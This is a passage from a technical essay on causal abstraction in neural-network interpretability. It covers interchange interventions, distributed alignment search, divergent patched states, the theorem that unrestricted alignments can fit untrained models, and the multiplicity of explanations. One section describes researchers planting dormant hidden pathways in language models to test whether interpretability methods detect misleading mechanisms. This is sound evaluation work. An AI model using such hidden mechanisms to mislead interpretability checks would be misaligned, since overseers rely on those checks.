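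They also differ on how much the network's division into neurons and layers matters. Both papers show that one can rewrite the three-neuron network in rotated coordinates so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 plays the role of *h*₃. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the distinction in this network artificial. They defend the distinction in GPT-2 because a similar rotation there would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

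### Harmless and harmful divergence

Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay within the set of states that inputs can produce is true when researchers replace a whole state, but not when they replace one direction. In the three-neuron network, inputs produce only states of the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so (3, 2, 1) is unnatural, and so is (1, 0, 5), the result of the patch on *h*₃. But (1, 0, 5) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in *h*₁, which nothing downstream uses, whereas (3, 2, 1) activates *h*₂, which is 0 for every input.

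Satchel Grant and colleagues develop this distinction in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They prove that patching individual neurons can produce unnatural states unless the neurons' natural values can occur in every combination. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found that DAS and two other common methods produced states in language models that differed from natural ones.

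They call a divergence harmless when the later computation gives the same result with or without it, and pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural inputs in class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. If researchers add the average difference between the classes to two states from class B, the network assigns both to class A. One of the resulting states activates the first unit, but the other activates only the third. The intervention succeeds both times, but the second success is not evidence about how the network normally recognizes class A.

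A divergence can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change, where the patched state gives the expected answer in every context the researchers test but a different answer in some other context. Because nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting how far the patched states diverge and trying the intervention in varied contexts. They stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researchers are claiming. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still make a claim about an intermediate layer false.

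Their remedy is to train DAS to produce more natural states:

1. Choose the values that the high-level variables should have after the swap.
2. Find natural states with those values and average them.
3. Penalize DAS according to the distance between the patched state and this average.

The penalty favours patched states that resemble the natural realizers of the same value. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, training DAS only to match the natural averages reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes absent from training.

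The penalty applies to both harmless and harmful divergence. Grant and colleagues say that a hidden pathway may remain even after the distance is reduced, and that they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance which successful patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, but an intervention could activate them by pushing later activations outside their usual range. Liu and Chen tested about 1.4 million interventions,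 then switched the pathways off to see which successful ones had depended on them.

Distance from natural states did not reliably identify the misleading successes, which depended on a planted pathway, as it should have if unnatural states were the problem. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, so the misleading successes were usually closer to natural states than the others were. On the other task, it never scored above 0.62.

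Liu and Chen propose a method that forces neurons later in the network back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. They acknowledge that this is partly by design, because the method looks for neurons outside their range. When they spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. First moving the activations closer to natural combinations improved the scores in most cases, but Qwen2.5-7B still scored only 0.48 on the pronoun task.

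DAS was very good at finding the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when DAS was allowed to use pathways that visibly affected individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

Results for the unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% did so on the "is" or "are" task when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal. The low rates in the other models give some support to Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is in practice. But the check can miss pathways that involve only unusual combinations of individually normal activations,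 so the true shares could be higher.

These results also count against a simple rule in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers. The library labels a patched state pernicious if it is far from the natural average and the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect. This rule would label the state (1, 0, 5) pernicious, even though it works through the right neuron. It would do the same for any patch that works and produces an unusual state.

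Comparing an intervention with a control can rule out general disruption as the cause of its effect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions on Gemma 3 shifted activations by similar amounts at two neighbouring positions in the text, but had markedly different effects on the confidence the model expressed. General disruption would not explain that difference, though a hidden pathway that starts at only one of the positions still could explain it.

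### Which realizers should count

Whether realization independence holds depends on which states count as realizers. If every possible state of the three-neuron network counts, *h*₃ fails, because (1, 0, 5) gives an output of 5 and (1, 1, 5) gives 7. Only variables that determine 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, and therefore the output, pass. An alignment that met this condition would hold under any intervention on those neurons, but the condition is too strict to test how the network normally works.

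If instead only natural states count, every value has one realizer, because each input *x* produces a single state. The condition then holds trivially, even for *h*₁, which has no effect on the output. Swapping whole natural states can show that the layer carries the input, but not which neuron does. A claim based only on natural states is also limited to the inputs that produced them. A pathway in GPT-2 that is dormant on text about Mary and John may be active on other text.

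An intermediate choice is to let each neuron take any value it takes naturally, in any combination. The permitted states are then (*a*, 0, *b*) for any numbers *a* and *b*. *h*₃ passes, because the output is always *b*, while *h*₁ and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 fail. This agrees with Makelov and colleagues. But if we apply the same rule in the rotated coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes and *h*₃ fails. So deciding which realizers count includes deciding which units of the network are natural, and that is part of what the two groups dispute. Liu and Chen's pathways through 128 neurons are another reason for caution, since an unnatural combination can have an unnatural effect even when each neuron's value is ordinary.

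Which realizers to include depends on what a researcher wants to claim. An explanation of how GPT-2 normally identifies the indirect object can reasonably include natural states and those that differ from them only in ways that later layers ignore. A prediction of how an edit will affect a model has to include whatever states the edit will produce, natural or not. Makelov and colleagues accept that an edit may legitimately use a dormant pathway to change a fact, but the edit's success does not show that the model had stored the fact there.

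We also have to specify the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching a component includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects, these interactions can hide an important component or make another look more important than it is. So two realizers might have the same effect in one base run and different effects in another.

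Woodward's weaker condition, that almost all realizers have the same effect, does not settle the matter either. A heat bath almost never puts a gas in an exceptional state. DAS is more like the machine that fires atoms in parallel, because it searches for directions with a strong effect and so can find exceptional states however rare they are.

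## Untrained networks and unrestricted mappings

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable only among rotations of a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any change of coordinates that can be reversed after a swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with this freedom, and under some further assumptions, a network can be aligned with any algorithm that gives the same answers. In experiments, they even aligned an algorithm with untrained language models.

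### Relabelling a hidden state

A small invented network shows how this can happen. It takes two bits, *a* and *b*, and outputs *a*. Its hidden layer has two neurons that copy the input, so *h*₁ = *a* and *h*₂ = *b*. The output is 1 if *h*₁ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so *h*₂ has no effect on it.

Suppose a researcher thinks the network first compares the bits, setting *P* to 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then outputs *P* if *b* is 0 and the opposite of *P* if *b* is 1. This algorithm is a roundabout way to calculate *a*, so it always gives the same answer as the network.

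The network never compares the bits, but its hidden state retains both of them. The researcher can therefore relabel each state with the values that *P* and *b* would have:

| Input and hidden state | New label (*P*, *b*) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

When the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), swapping only *P* gives the label (1, 0). This label belongs to the hidden state (1, 0), so the output changes from 0 to 1, as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the algorithm's prediction for all 16 combinations of base and source, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

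No rotation could achieve this. Suppose the base is (0, 0). Under a rotation, the effects of swaps on *h*₁ are additive, so the source (1, 1) must change *h*₁ by the sum of the changes from (1, 0) and (0, 1). *P* is 1 for each of those two sources, so each must raise *h*₁ above 0.5, and (1, 1) must then raise it above 1. But *P* is 0 for (1, 1), so the algorithm predicts an output of 0.

### The theorem

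In the copying network, every swap leads to a hidden state that some input produces. In larger networks, swaps usually create new combinations of coordinates, and the proof by Sutter and colleagues takes advantage of this. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
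3. For every layer and every possible answer, some hidden state makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly without any intervention.

For a layer that contains one of the algorithm's variables, the construction goes as follows:

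1. Relabel the hidden states that can occur so that each coordinate, on its own, identifies the whole state. There are enough labels because the states are countable and the real numbers are not.
2. Assign one coordinate to the variable. Since this coordinate identifies the state, a realization map τ can read the variable's value from it. The spare coordinates also identify the state, so they preserve everything else the algorithm needs.
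3. Consider a swap. It combines the variable's coordinate from the source with the other coordinates from the base. If the two states differ, this combination does not yet correspond to any hidden state.
4. Work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and assign the combination to a hidden state that makes the network output the same thing. Assumption 3 guarantees that there is one. Very small changes to that state leave the answer the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from, and each combination can have its own.
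5. Extend the relabelling to all remaining states so that it is reversible, then go on to the next layer.

One could treat the copying network the same way. If we number its inputs 1 to 4 in the order of the table and label their hidden states (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), swaps create twelve mixed labels. The label (3, 1) combines *P* = 1 from the third input with *b* = 0 from the first, so the output should be 1, and the researcher can assign this label to the hidden state (0.8, 0.2). The label (4, 1) should give 0, so it can be assigned to (0.1, 0.3). For a different algorithm, the researcher would only need to choose a different list of twelve states.

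The second and third inputs provide two realizers of *P* = 1, and realization independence now holds because the researcher chose hidden states that produce the same output. Causal feature learning also guarantees realization independence by construction, but it groups states by effects they already have. Here the researcher decides what effect a swap will have by choosing which state to put into the network.

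The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Some networks violate the second because common operations can turn different activations into the same number, but Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it. The third can fail when a model has so many possible words that some can never be its most likely output, though this seems to be rare. The fifth requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, so the theorem does not show that any network fits any algorithm. The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone could learn the alignment from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

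### Experiments with untrained networks

To find out what researchers can learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, where DAS had reached 100% accuracy. They compared alignments based on single neurons, on rotations, and on reversible neural networks, which can represent more complex functions as they get larger.

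With rotations, accuracy for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially in the trained network's third layer. With a reversible network as the alignment, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the drop with rotations is not evidence that the network has already combined the equalities by the third layer. The most complex alignment even exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

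One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50% accuracy under every alignment. Further tests suggested that the hidden layers retain the first object, so the researchers think their reversible network was too small to learn the alignment.

The other main experiment tested Pythia language models on identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named in the sentence and outputs the other name. Of the four model sizes, those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet with a reversible network, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. After training, accuracy was lower for the two smallest models, possibly because their hidden states had become too similar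 for the alignment to extract the necessary information.

The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task at about step 3,000 of its training. How well the algorithm aligned with it before then depended on the complexity of the alignment:

| Alignment | Accuracy over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Follows the model's own ability and is nearly perfect only at the end |
| Reversible network with 1 or 2 layers | Eventually becomes perfect |
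| Reversible network with 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network with 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they cannot do the task. They can still score well because interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap. An untrained model's hidden states differ from sentence to sentence, so they contain the information the algorithm needs. The alignment can learn to extract this information, compute the correct name, and give the later layers a state that produces it. The model is certain to keep its own wrong answer only when a state is swapped with itself.

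If researchers could find a realization map that satisfies realization independence whether or not a network ran the algorithm, finding one is no evidence that it does. The more easily the search could have succeeded anyway, the weaker the evidence. Repeating the search on an untrained model gives a rough measure of how easily it succeeds. In the Pythia experiment, the eight-layer alignment did as well on the untrained model, which could not be running the algorithm, as on the trained model, which might be, so its success shows almost nothing. A rotation did well only on the trained model, so its success is stronger evidence.

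### Woodward's coherence requirement

Woodward anticipated that a variable might meet his conditions and still not be a proper cause. In a footnote to *Downward Causation and Levels*, he imagines a variable that is "highly distributed, non-compact or not simply connected". Roughly, its realizers are scattered across the space of lower-level states, or form a region with holes in it. Such a variable might not correspond to anything people could measure or manipulate with procedures at its own level.

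He suggests excluding such variables by also requiring that a high-level variable have a certain coherence. His example is a heat bath, which affects all the molecules of a gas in a coordinated way. He says he does not know how to state this condition precisely, and he does not develop it because all his examples of downward causation seem to satisfy it.

Temperature depends on every molecule in the gas, yet a thermometer can measure it and a heat bath can change it without anyone calculating τ, so being distributed cannot be the main problem. By contrast, raising the relabelled variable *P* from 0 to 1 without changing *b* requires adding 1 to *h*₁ if the hidden state is (0, 0) and subtracting 1 if it is (1, 1). No fixed change to the network works in both cases, so anyone who wants to raise *P* must first read the whole hidden state. With the theorem's construction, they would also have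 to look up the result in a table.

A variable found by a rotation is usually easier to intervene on uniformly, because adding the same vector to any state raises the variable's coordinate by the same amount. But a variable doesn't have to be linear to allow a uniform intervention. If a network represented the days of the week as points on a circle, turning every point by a seventh of the circle would move each day to the next. This operation is simple and uniform, even though it moves different points in different directions. To apply Woodward's condition to networks, someone would still have to specify which operations count as higher-level.

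### Restricting the alignment

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear alignments, such as rotations. This rules out the theorem's construction, and in the Pythia experiment the results then tracked the model's ability. But the restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. They may miss variables that a network uses if they allow only linear maps, but they can find variables it does not use if they allow every map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

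It is unclear how often the linear restriction excludes a real variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) says that no large pretrained language model is known to realize a causal variable non-linearly. It does cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Sutter and colleagues count the circular arrangement of weekdays as evidence of non-linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues count the same research as evidence of linear features with several dimensions. A rotation can isolate the plane in which the circle lies.

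Linear maps can also be too permissive. In some of the Pythia experiments, a linear alignment had higher accuracy than the model itself, which suggests that even a rotation can help solve the task. Makelov and colleagues' result with random weights in GPT-2 also suggests this.

One could instead limit how complex an alignment can be without requiring it to be linear. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a sufficiently complex probe can memorize the answers it is supposed to find in the activations. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize, or reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, but never agreed on a standard. The Pythia results suggest that reporting results at every level of complexity is useful, since training changed how complex an alignment had to be, but they do not show how much complexity to allow.

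A third restriction is that the alignment must work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, which is good evidence that the alignment had fit the particular names rather than a general variable. But their other alignments did generalize to held-out data, so ordinary held-out examples are not a strict enough test. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that should not matter if the hypothesis is right.

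Even that would not exclude the copying network's *P*. The formula *P* = |*h*₁ − *h*₂| is short, and a researcher who derived it from three of the four inputs would find that it also fit the fourth. Requiring linearity would exclude it, and so would requiring coherence, at least if coherence requires one operation to raise *P* in every state. An alignment can therefore be simple and work on every input without describing what the network does.

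### Many explanations of one network

Several explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests even without complex alignments. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1.

They first proposed an algorithm, then searched for groups of neurons whose activations could realize its variables. They tested only two algorithms but found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. None of these alignments depended on a rotation or a reversible network.

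They also began with circuits, removing parts of the network and checking whether the rest could compute the function alone. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", whenever this fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

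Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and that of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce them significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

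These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network can calculate a value in one layer and pass it on to the next, in which case both locations are right. An explanation of a function of two bits also has very few chances to fail. The finding that two different algorithms fit the same network perfectly is harder to dismiss, because both passed every available swap.

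Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the researchers' experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron justifies rejecting a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or checking it against several independent criteria. They also consider that uniqueness may not matter as long as an explanation helps people predict or control the network, but this would not satisfy someone who wants to know which calculation the network performs.

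### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They compare the result to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that if a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then almost everything implements almost every computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the causal relations that the computation requires. Interchange interventions test for these relations, but the theorem shows that the problem returns if the mapping is unrestricted.

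In their view, a network implements an algorithm if one can redescribe its states reversibly and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. They discuss a circuit, much like the copying network, that computes the whole answer to the equality task in one step and separately records whether the first pair matches, without using that record. Under a suitable redescription, the circuit implements an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. They acknowledge that many people would deny that it implements this algorithm, but attribute this to beliefs about what makes a good explanation.

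Geiger and colleagues keep the definition because, they argue, interventionism is about control. If an alignment is perfect, a researcher can set any variable of the algorithm, leave the others alone, and get the predicted output. But with the theorem's construction, this control comes from knowing in advance which hidden states produce which answers, and the algorithm only determines which answer to produce. Geiger and colleagues also report that reversible networks could not learn the alignments, which would make the problem mainly theoretical. The networks could not learn an alignment for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they did learn perfect alignments with untrained Pythia models.

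They do not claim that every implementation explains a network's behaviour. Researchers usually see only a small sample of what a network does, want to know how it will change with further training, and have only a rough idea of where a task begins and ends. A good explanation should help with all of this. For example, suppose a child can tell whether the relation between two shapes is the same as the relation between two faces. If the child does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to do as well with arrows in place of faces. An alignment that was a table of shapes and faces would give us no reason to expect this.

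Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues as evidence that alignments can help in this way. Huang and colleagues used linear alignments to predict how language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, a model has to say whether a price lies between two others, and its answer should not depend on whether the prices are in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues expect predictions to succeed when the variables are native to how the network works, but they give no general test for whether a variable is native. They think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

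This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than most readers would assume. It also affects what counts as a mistake. For the adding network that treats 5 + 0 as 6, an algorithm with that exception built in fits perfectly, while ordinary addition does not. We can say that the network represents the sum incorrectly only if we prefer ordinary addition, even though it is the less accurate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference can be justified if simpler algorithms better predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

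Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also regard a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient. They ask whether two models work in the same way, which does not require choosing an algorithm. Their method creates several variants of each model by altering parts that seem irrelevant to a task. It then checks whether a model's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score near 1 means the method cannot tell the models apart.

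On the indirect-object task, average similarity scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier research on their circuits. This could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But the method needs a circuit to identify which parts are irrelevant, and it measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one model's states into the other's. It therefore relies on the same assumption about linear representation as DAS, and researchers cannot determine from a high score which algorithm the two models share.
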